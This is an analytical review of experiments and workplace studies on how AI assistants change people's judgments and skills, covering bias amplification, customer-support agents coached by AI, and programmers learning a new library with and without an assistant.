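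The network enlarged the bias because people's answers were so noisy. They had been right only 63% of the time, so the faces were a poor guide to the answers the network had to predict. When the evidence is weak, a model can reduce its errors by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on two artificial sets of labels, each with a three-point tilt towards "sad". The network reproduced the three-point bias when the labels were otherwise accurate, but called every set of faces sad when they were otherwise random.

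Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. They first judged 150 sets alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. The researchers measured the bias in people's first answers to each set, so copying the network's answer to that set could not explain the result. These first answers were "sad" 56% of the time on average, and 61% of the time in the last of six blocks.

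For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people. They showed 50 participants the earlier human answers and then had them judge new sets. These participants said "sad" 55% of the time, so they did not increase the bias as the network had. Another 50 people worked with these participants' answers and did not become measurably more biased. The researchers also misled two more groups of 50 about their partner. One group worked with the network but thought it was a person, and the other worked with human answers but thought they came from an AI.

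| Actual partner | What participants were told | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed | Rise in "sad" answers over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The table shows that whether people deferred to their partner in the moment depended mostly on whether they thought it was an AI, while how much bias they learned depended more on the answers they saw. People deferred to human answers labelled as AI almost as often as to the real network, but they learned much less bias from the human answers. If a company persuaded its staff to defer less to an AI assistant, they might therefore still pick up the assistant's habits.

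The comparison between AI and human partners is not quite a fair test of which influences people more, because the human partners had much less bias to pass on. The network answered "sad" in 65% of cases and the human partners in 55%. People who thought the network was human also learned its bias, which suggests that they could learn one from a strongly biased colleague too. The experiment does show that the network amplified a bias too small to spread between people into one large enough for them to learn.

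Another experiment tested accurate advice as well as biased advice. 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working in turn with three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by an average of 25 points, and one made errors that were just as large on average but randomly too high or too low. Again, people gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.

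With the biased algorithm, people overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 when they worked alone. The algorithm with random errors produced no significant bias. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Practice may explain part of that improvement, since everyone began by working alone. But errors stayed higher with the other two algorithms (14.7 and 14.4), and the order of the three varied between people. This is better evidence for a learned benefit than the tissue experiment, because people's estimates became more precise instead of just shifting in one direction.

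Two follow-up experiments, with 50 people each, each used a single algorithm for five blocks. The learned bias reached about 5 points on average with the biased algorithm, and errors fell by about 3.6 points with the accurate one. Both effects grew from block to block. In the main experiment, people said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from the two.

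Not every study finds that influence builds up in this way. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) tested whether each further exposure to AI-generated faces increased their effect on ratings of how hireable and trustworthy people seem, and found no sign that it did. The results may differ because Glickman and Sharot's participants compared their own answers with the machine's hundreds of times, which gave them a steady signal about which way to adjust, whereas someone who only looks at a face gets no such signal.

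Glickman and Sharot also used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. They asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the images showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold only about 44% of those jobs. A hundred participants chose which of six people, each with a different combination of race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. Half then looked at the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and the other half looked at abstract patterns. When they chose again, the first group picked the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. In the other group, the share went from 28% to 27%.

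People made their second set of choices without the AI images, so the image experiment counts as an unaided test. The AI was never switched off in the experiments with faces and dots, so they show that people's own answers shifted while they were working with a machine, but not that the shift lasted. The image experiment has a different weakness. Someone who has just seen a hundred screens of financial managers might reasonably treat the images as evidence when asked who is likely to be one. Glickman and Sharot themselves say that learning from an AI can be perfectly rational if one believes it is better at the task.

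### Objections to the experiments

Sorting coloured cells is much easier than diagnosing patients. Vicente and colleagues argue that this makes their result more worrying, because an AI that can mislead people on a task they do almost perfectly alone should mislead them more on a hard one. That is plausible while people are following the AI's advice, but less so for errors that remain after it is switched off. Real diagnostic rules come with reasons, and a student who learns a bad one will eventually meet a textbook, a colleague or a patient that contradicts it. In the experiment, only a short instruction at the start contradicted the AI. But a beginner on a ward often has no clear rule to fall back on, so nothing may seem wrong when the AI suggests a bad one.

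The lack of feedback is a more serious objection, because students who never learn whether their answers are right have little reason to prefer their original rule to the AI's. The researchers had also described the AI as a tool to help doctors detect the syndrome early. A thoughtful student could have concluded that it recognised early cases that the simple rule missed.

It is unclear how much feedback would help. In a simulated diagnosis experiment by Cabitza and Vicente (2026), some medical students received advice alone, some also saw how confident the AI was, and some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. All of them later diagnosed cases alone, including some that depended on a criterion nobody had told them about. In a reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the feedback group got 56% of those cases right, compared with 48% for advice alone and 46% for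 confidence ratings. But "positive" was the correct answer in every one of those cases, and the feedback group did worse on cases with known criteria (74%, compared with 78% and 80%). Overall accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups. The feedback may have taught students the hidden criterion, or it may only have made them more likely to answer "positive".

That experiment tested whether students would learn something useful, so it does not settle whether feedback removes a learned error. In Vinas and colleagues' experiment, physicians trusted meaningless labels despite immediate feedback. Feedback probably works best when it clearly shows that the advice was wrong, as a biopsy result can. A patient's recovery is much weaker evidence about the advice, because the patient might have recovered anyway.

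Critics can also object that the fake AI's error was unusually regular. It was wrong on every sample of one type and right on everything else, which made its labels easy to learn as a rule. Real models' errors are less regular, and the dot experiment suggests that this matters, since random errors of the same average size did not bias people. However, people did pick up the bias of the network in the face experiment, which was right only about two-thirds of the time and had a general bias rather than a neat rule. They also picked up Stable Diffusion's bias, which the researchers had not designed. The learned shifts in those two experiments were around six percentage points, compared with 13 to 26 for the mislabelled tissue samples. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but it would not be surprising if less regular errors passed on more weakly.

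The hardest objection to answer is that the errors may not last. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but they ran their unaided test straight after the assisted phase. They report that an entire online session lasted about 13 or 14 minutes in the 2026 experiments with the same task. Vicente and colleagues ask for future studies to test people after a proper interval. Glickman and Sharot likewise say they do not know how long the bias lasts.

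The same problem affects the best-known evidence on lost learning, a study in which school students did worse in an unaided exam after practising with an unrestricted AI tutor. The students took the exam in the same session, minutes after practising. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also found that the loss was less certain than it had seemed. After they corrected for the small number of classrooms, only 44, the plausible range ran from a loss of about 12 points on a 100-point scale to a gain of 1.5. Their reanalysis weakens the case that the tutor harmed the students' learning, but it does not show that they learned just as much.

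Researchers have run longer tests with correct information. In an experiment by Corbett and Tangen (2026), 375 people who firmly believed a myth about psychology either discussed it with an AI that corrected them, read a textbook-style passage, or had a neutral conversation with an AI. In a reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the AI-corrected group's belief in the myth was 37 points lower than the neutral group's immediately afterwards, on a 100-point scale. The gap was 30 points after ten days and 21 after two months. It narrowed mostly because the neutral group's belief fell by about ten points without any correction, while the AI-corrected group's rose by only six. More people had dropped out of the neutral group by then, so how much each group contributed to the narrowing is uncertain.

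People can therefore keep what an AI has taught them for at least two months. But the corrections were true, and the AI argued for them in a conversation tailored to each person, whereas the medical students got only one-word labels. An error learned from labels might fade sooner because the learner has no argument to remember. Or it might last longer, because a person who doesn't know they have learned a rule is unlikely to look for evidence against it.

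## Customer-support agents coached by an AI

The laboratory tests of lasting errors ended within minutes of the AI's removal. Researchers can study customer support over a much longer period, because employers store every chat and high turnover means there are always beginners. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large US software company. The paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, is the main workplace evidence on people who learn a job with an AI assistant.

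Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. The agents helped owners of small American businesses with payroll, taxes or lost passwords. A typical chat took about 40 minutes. The data cover three million chats from September 2019 to June 2021. During that time, 1,636 agents received the assistant, most in the autumn and winter of 2020–21.

### How the assistant was trained

The assistant used a language model of the GPT-3 generation, about two years before ChatGPT. Its developers trained it further on the company's past chats, each labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. The model could therefore learn what top agents did differently, such as often asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis, without anyone writing it down as a rule. The developers then added norms of their own by training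 the model to favour replies that expressed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

During a chat, the assistant suggested replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and links to the company's documents. Only the agent could see these suggestions, and the agent decided what to send. When the model had too little training data for a situation, it offered nothing. On an ordinary day, 30–40% of chats had no suggestions.

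The gaps in the assistant's suggestions probably affected how agents learned. The fake AI in the tissue experiment labelled every sample, whereas this assistant gave no suggestions in some of the situations where it was most likely to be wrong. Agents also got regular practice at answering alone.

### Who worked faster, and by how much

The company could train only a few agents at a time and had a limited number of licences, so agents on the same team received the assistant in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences to estimate its effect:

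problems solved per hour = agent + month + tenure + β × AI + chance

Here AI is 1 in months when the agent has the assistant and 0 otherwise. The agent term accounts for fixed differences between people, the month term for busy periods such as tax season, and the tenure term for ordinary improvement with experience. The assistant's effect, β, was 0.30 problems per hour, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97. Other standard methods for this kind of data gave estimates from 0.22 to 0.58, or about 11% to 29%, so the 15% is not very precise. With the assistant, agents finished each chat 3.7 minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. On average, the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

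Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, around 30%. The most skilled fifth and agents with more than a year in the job gained almost nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve, because an agent who pastes in good answers can solve more problems without learning anything.

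Agents followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average, counting both those they copied and those they retyped in very similar words. The fifth of agents who followed it least in their first month still became 10% more productive, while the fifth who followed it most gained close to 25%. Following the advice may have caused the larger gain, or the agents who followed it most may have been those it suited best. Agents would probably follow a current model more often, which would give them more chances to pick up both its good habits and its mistakes.

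The assistant shortened chats by about 15% on an agent's least familiar topics and 10% on the most familiar. If Greengrass is right that unfamiliar cases teach people the most, the assistant helped most where agents could have learned the most by working alone.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test of cause and effect, because the AI was assigned at random. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 agents on its shopping site Taobao, while another 3,045 worked without it. All had been in the job for less than a year. They dealt mainly with refunds, exchanges and shipping fees, in chats that averaged under eight minutes. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution only at the start of each chat.

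Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These effects are small partly because agents often ignored the suggestions. Access raised the share of chats in which an agent used them by only 25.4 percentage points, so the effect of using the assistant in every chat would be about

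8.2% / 0.254 ≈ 32%

for the time needed to identify the problem. The same calculation gives chats that are 4.2% shorter and ratings that are 0.18 points higher. It assumes that access changes nothing for agents who ignore the suggestions, and Ni and colleagues found no sign of an effect on agents who never used them.

However, customers came back with the same problem just as often when agents had access to the assistant. About 38% did so within three days, and the margin of error on the effect of access was only about 0.4 percentage points either way. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules, which fixed the remedies agents could offer with or without the assistant. The result is also mild evidence that the assistant did not spread many wrong solutions, because customers who received one would probably have returned.

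A third experiment also found that beginners benefit most. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied a company that switched on an assistant for different agents on different dates. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the experiment ran for a year with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations, and agents with the assistant replied 22% faster. For a hypothetical agent on the first day of work, reply time would fall by an estimated 70% or so. Zhang and Narayandas equate the assistant with nearly five months of experience, which is close to the head start the software company's new agents gained.

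### What agents could do during an outage

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could also approximate a test of agents working unaided, because the assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions jumped to almost 100%. The researchers compared the length of agents' chats during large outages with their length before the agents had the assistant. If agents had only been copying suggestions, their chats should have returned to the old length.

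A month after receiving the assistant, agents were hardly faster during an outage than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The third of agents who followed its advice most closely in their first month kept much of their speed during outages, while the third who followed it least closely showed no improvement, even after months of access.

Learning would produce this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learned by trying a suggestion and watching the customer's reaction, so an agent who never follows the advice to pause and sum up the conversation will not find out that customers like it. The assistant may also have been a better coach than the managers, who met each agent once a week and often pointed to a weak number, such as long handling times, without explaining how to improve it.

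The size of the effect is much less certain. Agents' chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before during outages, compared with 10% to 15% when the assistant was working. This is probably because the chats themselves differed, since outages were rare and not random, rather than because agents did better without the assistant. Some agents also kept their suggestions during outages, because a fault might affect only one server or only the people who logged in after a crash. The difference between agents who followed the suggestions closely and the rest is more convincing, although the close followers may just have been more eager to improve.

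The outage test cannot show whether agents also learned wrong answers. The company recorded solved problems by month, not by chat, so chat length was the main outcome available. For example, a customer may be unable to track employees' hours on business trips. If the customer has the premium version, the agent needs to look for a fault. If the customer has the standard version, the solution is to upgrade. An agent who had picked up a habit of recommending the upgrade without checking the version would finish quickly in an outage, and the test would count this as a gain.

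The monthly figures are somewhat reassuring. The share of problems that agents solved rose by 1.3 percentage points with the assistant, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. That share should have fallen if agents were giving many wrong answers. But an error on one uncommon type of problem would barely affect the average.

A better test would check whether the agents who followed the assistant's suggestions most closely repeated its regular mistakes during outages. This may be possible because the data include the text of each message and the assistant's output, but someone would first have to work out which suggestions were wrong.

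Alibaba's data contain a rough measure of bad advice. Ni and colleagues compared the type of problem each suggestion implied with the type the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The fifth of agents with the lowest customer ratings adopted 40.4% of suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that did not. The fifth with the highest ratings adopted 19.7% and 15.5%, respectively. Agents in both groups seem to have been poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

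That reading may be too harsh. The researchers sorted suggestions by keywords and counted many general ones, such as "How may I help you?", as mismatches, although sending them does no harm. The measure can also miss real mistakes, since an agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis may record it as the customer's problem, and the suggestion then counts as a match. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment ended. Ni and colleagues leave long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

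### Whose language the agents learned

An assistant trained on the best agents' chats ought to make other agents write more like them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the text similarity between the most and least skilled fifths of agents. It stayed at about 0.55 among agents without the assistant and rose to 0.61 among those with it. Even a top agent's own chats from before and after the assistant arrived had a similarity of only 0.67, so the assistant closed about half the gap between 0.55 and that level. The less skilled agents changed their writing more, which suggests that they moved towards the top agents rather than the reverse.

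Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, partly because what agents write depends on what customers ask. A more basic problem is that the agents could see the suggestions while they wrote, so two agents who pasted the same sentence would sound alike even if neither had learned to write that way.

The assistant in the Alibaba experiment helped only at the start of each chat, so later messages give a hint of whether it changed how agents write on their own. In the opening stage, using the assistant made agents' messages about 7.7 Chinese characters longer, compared with an average of about 16 characters per message over a whole chat, and made their vocabulary more varied. Later in the same chats, without suggestions to copy, their messages were neither longer nor more varied than those of agents without the assistant, but they still replied about 8% faster in the closing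 stage. Agents seem to have kept the faster pace in unassisted work but not the assistant's wording. However, four weeks may have been too short for them to change their style, and Alibaba's standard procedures probably left them little room to do so.

The software company's agents also moved towards American English. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Gemini, Google's language model, to give each agent's side of a conversation two scores from 1 to 5, one for how easy the text was to understand and one for how likely it was that a native speaker of American English had written it. For the second score, they told Gemini to look for "adherence to American cultural norms" as well as correct grammar. Both scores rose after agents received the assistant, and rose more for agents in the Philippines than for those in the United States.

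The first score measures how clear the English is, and the second measures how native it sounds. Filipino agents often tell customers to "have a blessed day", which is polite, grammatical and easy to understand but counts as non-native on the second scale. "I could care less" is literally illogical, yet it counts as native because Americans say it. An agent who drops the blessing and adopts American idioms will score higher on the second scale without becoming any clearer. Researchers have also found this shift towards Western style in other kinds of writing.

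This may still be a reasonable norm for the job, since the customers were American. The agents also became clearer, not just more native-sounding. But the researchers chose the scale, and nobody tested whether customers minded the blessing. The check on Gemini's scoring was also fairly weak. Human reviewers gave 100 conversations an average native-speaker score of 4.22 and Gemini gave them 4.29, but the averages could be this close even if the two sets of scores differed on which agents sounded native.

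The assistant also seems to have passed on some useful manners to agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored the emotional tone of messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Customers' average tone rose by 0.18 from a baseline of 0.14, and they asked to speak to a manager almost 25% less often. Agents' tone rose by only 0.02, but it was already about 0.9 and had little room to improve. Customers may have been more pleasant because agents solved their problems faster, or because the agents' wording was better in ways the tone score cannot detect. New agents with the assistant were about 40% less likely to quit in a given month, although the company may have given it to people it expected to stay.

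In the experiment by Zhang and Narayandas, the assistant made agents' messages more informative and more focused on solutions, but it increased their empathy most. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription responded well. Those who complained repeatedly about the same problem, such as late deliveries, were hardly any happier, because kinder messages did not fix the problem. This resembles Alibaba's finding that ratings improved but the number of returning customers did not fall.

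Replying quickly could backfire when a chatbot had failed to help a customer and passed them to a human agent. A very quick reply made the customer suspect another bot. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, a longer delay improved customers' mood in those chats. An agent who has learned from an assistant that faster is always better would have to unlearn that for chats like these.

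### Why the best agents did not improve

The top agents had the least to gain from an assistant trained on chats like their own. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour with it, and both the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. Yet they followed more of its suggestions over time, at the same pace as everyone else. Agents with more than a year in the job were more sceptical at first, following 30% of suggestions in the early months, compared with 37% for agents with less than three months, but the difference disappeared within five months.

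Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of these agents came to over-rely on the assistant because using the adequate reply already on the screen took less effort than writing an excellent one. The pay system may have encouraged this. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and the bonuses usually depended on how many chats an agent handled per hour and how many problems they solved.

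Top agents at Alibaba seemed to suffer more. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment, and the table shows the results for those who received the assistant.

| Group by earlier ratings | Average rating before | Average rating during | Estimated effect of access on ratings | Share of chats using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 | 39% |
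| Second | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 | 25% |
| Middle | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 | 22% |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 (not significant) | 18% |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 | 18% |

Part of this pattern may be luck evening out. The average agent had only about 37 ratings in the four weeks that decided their group. Single ratings vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so chance alone typically moves an agent's average by about

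1.8 / √37 ≈ 0.3 points

Some agents reached the highest fifth because they had a lucky month, and their ratings would probably have fallen the next month with or without an AI. Ratings in the lowest fifth would probably have risen, because some of those agents had had an unlucky month. Comparing each fifth with the same fifth of the control group would remove the problem. However, Ni and colleagues list adjustments only for individual agents, days and some features of the work, not for a separate trend in each fifth. Their estimates are also fairly close to the raw before-and-after changes.

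Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this kind of evening out at the software company and found little sign of it in the number of problems solved per hour. They do not report the same check for solution rates and customer satisfaction, the two measures on which top agents slipped.

Other evidence suggests that something did go wrong for Alibaba's best agents. When they used the assistant, the share of customers who came back within three days rose by an estimated 4.1 percentage points, and most of those extra customers came back within ten minutes. Luck in customer ratings is less likely to explain this rise, because the researchers did not sort the agents by how often customers came back.

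Ni and colleagues suggest disrupted workflow as the explanation. Alibaba's agents usually handled two or three chats at once, and a good agent presumably has a rhythm for moving between them. Top agents who used the assistant spent about 24% more time away from a given chat while they wrote in others. They also replied more slowly in its later stages, when the assistant no longer offered suggestions. A customer left waiting might give a poor rating or give up and start again. No other group spent significantly more time away. However, the 24% estimate is only weakly significant, and the researchers say only that their explanation is consistent with the evidence.

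The researchers reject over-reliance as the main cause because the best agents used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest and judged it more sceptically in a survey. This is good evidence that the best agents did not constantly copy it, but weaker evidence about the chats in which they did use a suggestion, since someone can consult an assistant rarely and still trust it too much when they do.

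The two explanations call for different remedies. If suggestions disrupt the best agents' workflow, a company could change when they appear or let those agents turn them off. If those agents rely on the suggestions too much, rewarding them for writing better answers than the assistant's would do more good. The explanation could also differ between workplaces, since an agent in a 40-minute technical chat has more opportunity to think of a better answer than one handling several refunds at once.

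### What the next model learns from

The best agents' habits also affect everyone who later uses the assistant, because the developers retrain it on agents' chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if top agents accept adequate suggestions instead of working out their own answers, the next version will have fewer new solutions to learn from. Adherence is 38%, so some of the text that enters the training data as human work came from the assistant. This could become a loop like the one Glickman and Sharot built between people and a neural network, although the main danger here is that agents will contribute fewer good ideas.

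The labels on the chats should offer some protection. If a suggestion fails to solve a problem, the chat will tend to be labeled with a poor outcome, and the next model can learn to avoid that suggestion. The labels help less when an answer works but a better one exists, because nobody sees the better one. They also do little to preserve variety in style, since a standard greeting can appear in thousands of successful chats without having helped in any of them.

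A change in the product or the tax rules would make the problem worse. Until someone finds the new solution, the assistant can learn only the old one from past chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the software company's products were fairly stable, and that an assistant in a faster-changing business might promote outdated practices.

The researchers found no decline in the assistant during the study. Agents who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who received an earlier one. But the main rollout lasted less than a year, and much of the training data came from people who had learned the job without the assistant. The researchers suggest paying skilled agents for the examples they contribute. One manager told them some contact centres already assign their best agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

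### AI feedback through human trainers

An AI can also shape how people work without advising them directly. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied the call centre of a European financial company whose customers asked about pensions and related matters. Its agents met a personal trainer about every two weeks. Before the company introduced the AI, the trainer prepared by choosing three of the agent's recent calls, and both trainers and agents complained that these calls were often unrepresentative. The new system analysed every call. It recorded time spent talking, in silence and on hold, identified the topic, and marked good and bad communication habits from a list the company had written. Trainers saw the results and decided what to pass on to the agents, who never had direct access.

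Calls became about 60 seconds, or 9%, shorter. Fouarge and colleagues quote a similar fall of 8.5% for the software company's chats, but these agents received no prompts while they spoke. The improvement therefore had to come from something they had learned, even if regular sessions kept refreshing it.

Newer agents shortened their calls by 17% and experienced agents by 7%. The newer agents put customers on hold for less time while they looked something up or asked a colleague, which suggests that they had filled gaps in their knowledge. The experienced agents improved mainly by speaking more concisely. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but the evidence for this is weak.

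The company introduced the system to four of its five teams, one at a time, with the fifth as the comparison group. The estimate of 60 seconds adjusts for how long agents had been in the job. Without that adjustment it is about 92 seconds, because the comparison group contained many veterans who had little left to learn. A trainer who happened to improve that summer could also account for some of the effect, since there were so few teams and each had only one trainer. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if the agents were independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

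A human trainer can catch some of the AI's mistakes. If the system marks a long silence as a fault when the customer was looking for a document, the trainer can listen to the call and ignore the mark. A trainer is less likely to correct a standard that the company built into the system, because every report uses it to define good work. Trainers who once relied partly on their own taste now all work from the same standards, so their agents may begin to sound more alike.

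The system counted "hedge words" such as "maybe" and "I think" as a weakness, because they can undermine customers' confidence, and experienced agents came to use fewer of them. They may have hedged less because they knew more, or only because they had learned that hedging looks bad in a report. In the second case, a caller asking about a pension would get an answer that sounded more confident but was no more reliable.

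## Programmers learning a new tool with an AI assistant

During the outages at the software company, researchers could see how fast support agents worked without their assistant, but not what the agents knew. Programmers are easier to test, because a researcher can take the assistant away and ask them to explain code or find its faults. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomized trial with 52 programmers. It took only about an hour per person, but is probably the most direct test so far of never-skilling among working adults.

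### The trial

The participants learned Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as waiting for a server's reply while doing other work. All the participants used Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the complete, correct solution on request.

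Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood Trio's concepts, could read Trio code, and could find errors in it. Nobody had to write code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want syntax errors to affect the scores.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17, so one of the averages may be slightly off. The reported effect size (0.738 standard deviations) implies a standard deviation of about 5.6 points within each group, and so a standard error for the gap of

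5.6 × √(1/26 + 1/26) ≈ 1.6 points

The true gap is plausibly between about 1 and 7 points, or 4% to 27% of the quiz. The trial is good evidence that the assistant reduced learning, but the size of the loss is very uncertain. The assistant also saved little time. People who used it took about 23 minutes and the others took about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Four people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, though.

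The participants were new to Trio, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the trial, nevertheless calls them "mostly junior". The group without the assistant did better on average at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show much about real beginners.

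The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison, and each type had only a few questions, so the ranking could change in a larger study. They offer a plausible explanation for it. The typical participant without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while the typical assistant user ran into one. Programmers can learn how Trio works from some of those errors. For example, Trio needs to receive a function that it can start itself. A programmer who calls the function first and passes on the result gets an error message, which someone who pastes in working code never sees.

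### Objections to the trial, and other trials

In a blog post, the software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when an AI does it, but disputes how much this matters. Half of the assistant's users retyped at least some of its code by hand instead of pasting it, and Goedecke calculates that the rest worked 25% faster than people without AI. Faster workers get through more tasks, so they might learn more in total. If learning simply adds up from task to task, the assistant's users would need to do

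67 / 50 ≈ 1.34

times as many tasks to keep up, and working 25% faster would go most of the way.

That calculation makes the assistant look better than it should, because quiz scores include what people already knew. Most participants (38 of 52) had used asyncio, a better-known Python library for the same kind of work, and could probably have answered some questions without using Trio. If everyone would have scored 30% beforehand, the assistant's users gained 20 percentage points and the others gained 37, so the assistant's users would need 1.85 times as many tasks to gain as much. Goedecke also suspects there is no real substitute for working through code by hand.

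Goedecke also complains that GPT-4o was already old. But a better model might not have helped people learn, since GPT-4o could already produce correct solutions to both tasks. If people learn from fixing errors, they could learn even less from an assistant that leaves them fewer to fix. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code with little human input, but they did not test one.

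Participants also had little reason to study Trio. They earned a flat fee, and the researchers encouraged them to work quickly. One participant who used the assistant admitted to getting "lazy" and reading the introduction less closely. An engineer who will need Trio for years might behave differently, though perhaps not under a deadline.

Other trials give mixed results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with ChatGPT scored 89% on a coding assignment, while 26 without it scored 69%. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the other group 53%, and the gap was the same two days later. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes people in this position as "borrowing skills from the AI". But one quiz question asked students to recall a line from their own submission,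 which tests memory more than skill and is harder for someone who did not write the line.

The best counterexample is a ten-session trial with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17, described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Some of them had help from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The two groups scored nearly the same on an unaided test, 61.3% with Codex and 62.9% without. A week later, the Codex group was if anything slightly better at modifying code. A learner can therefore use an assistant for several sessions without falling measurably behind. In the wider research summarized by *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), unaided ability after AI help is often flat or lower, depending on how people use the AI. Nobody has yet measured this effect across a whole workplace.

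### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Asked the AI again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
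| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Typing out the AI's code took longer than pasting it but doesn't seem to have helped people learn more.

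The individual rows deserve little trust. With a standard deviation of 5.6 points out of 27, or about 21%, the average of two people has a standard error of roughly

21 / √2 ≈ 15 percentage points

The 86% may mean only that two able programmers happened to work this way. The difference between the two halves is too large to attribute to chance as easily, but it may not show cause and effect. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or known more to begin with. Those who kept asking for repairs may have done so because they were already lost. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link.

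A trial in another subject gives some reason to think that how people use an assistant matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 95 undergraduates to study construction engineering with an AI and a structured way of prompting it, with an AI alone, or with lecture slides. On an unaided test, the students with structured prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides group, while those with an AI alone scored only 0.09 higher.

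### What a learner needs in order to filter advice

If people who learn with an assistant become worse at finding errors, they also become worse at noticing the assistant's errors. Students in the tissue experiment adopted a wrong rule even though they had already learned the right one. A programmer new to a library has no such rule and can easily mistake code that runs for code that is correct. Shen and Tamkin did not test this directly, since their quiz used errors they had planted rather than the assistant's own.

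An older study of security flaws suggests that knowledge does help people filter out an assistant's errors. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave five short security-related tasks to 47 people, mostly students, 33 of whom had an assistant running on Codex. On four of the five tasks, the assistant's users wrote secure code less often than the others. In the database task, 36% of them left the code open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets text typed by a user run as a database command, compared with 7% of the others (one person out of 14). The assistant's users nevertheless rated their answers as more secure on average.

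In the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, while people with some experience copied 7%. The encryption task showed a similar gap, but the other three tasks showed hardly any. Most of the secure answers (87%) differed substantially from anything the assistant had written, so users had usually needed to improve its code. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for experience, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

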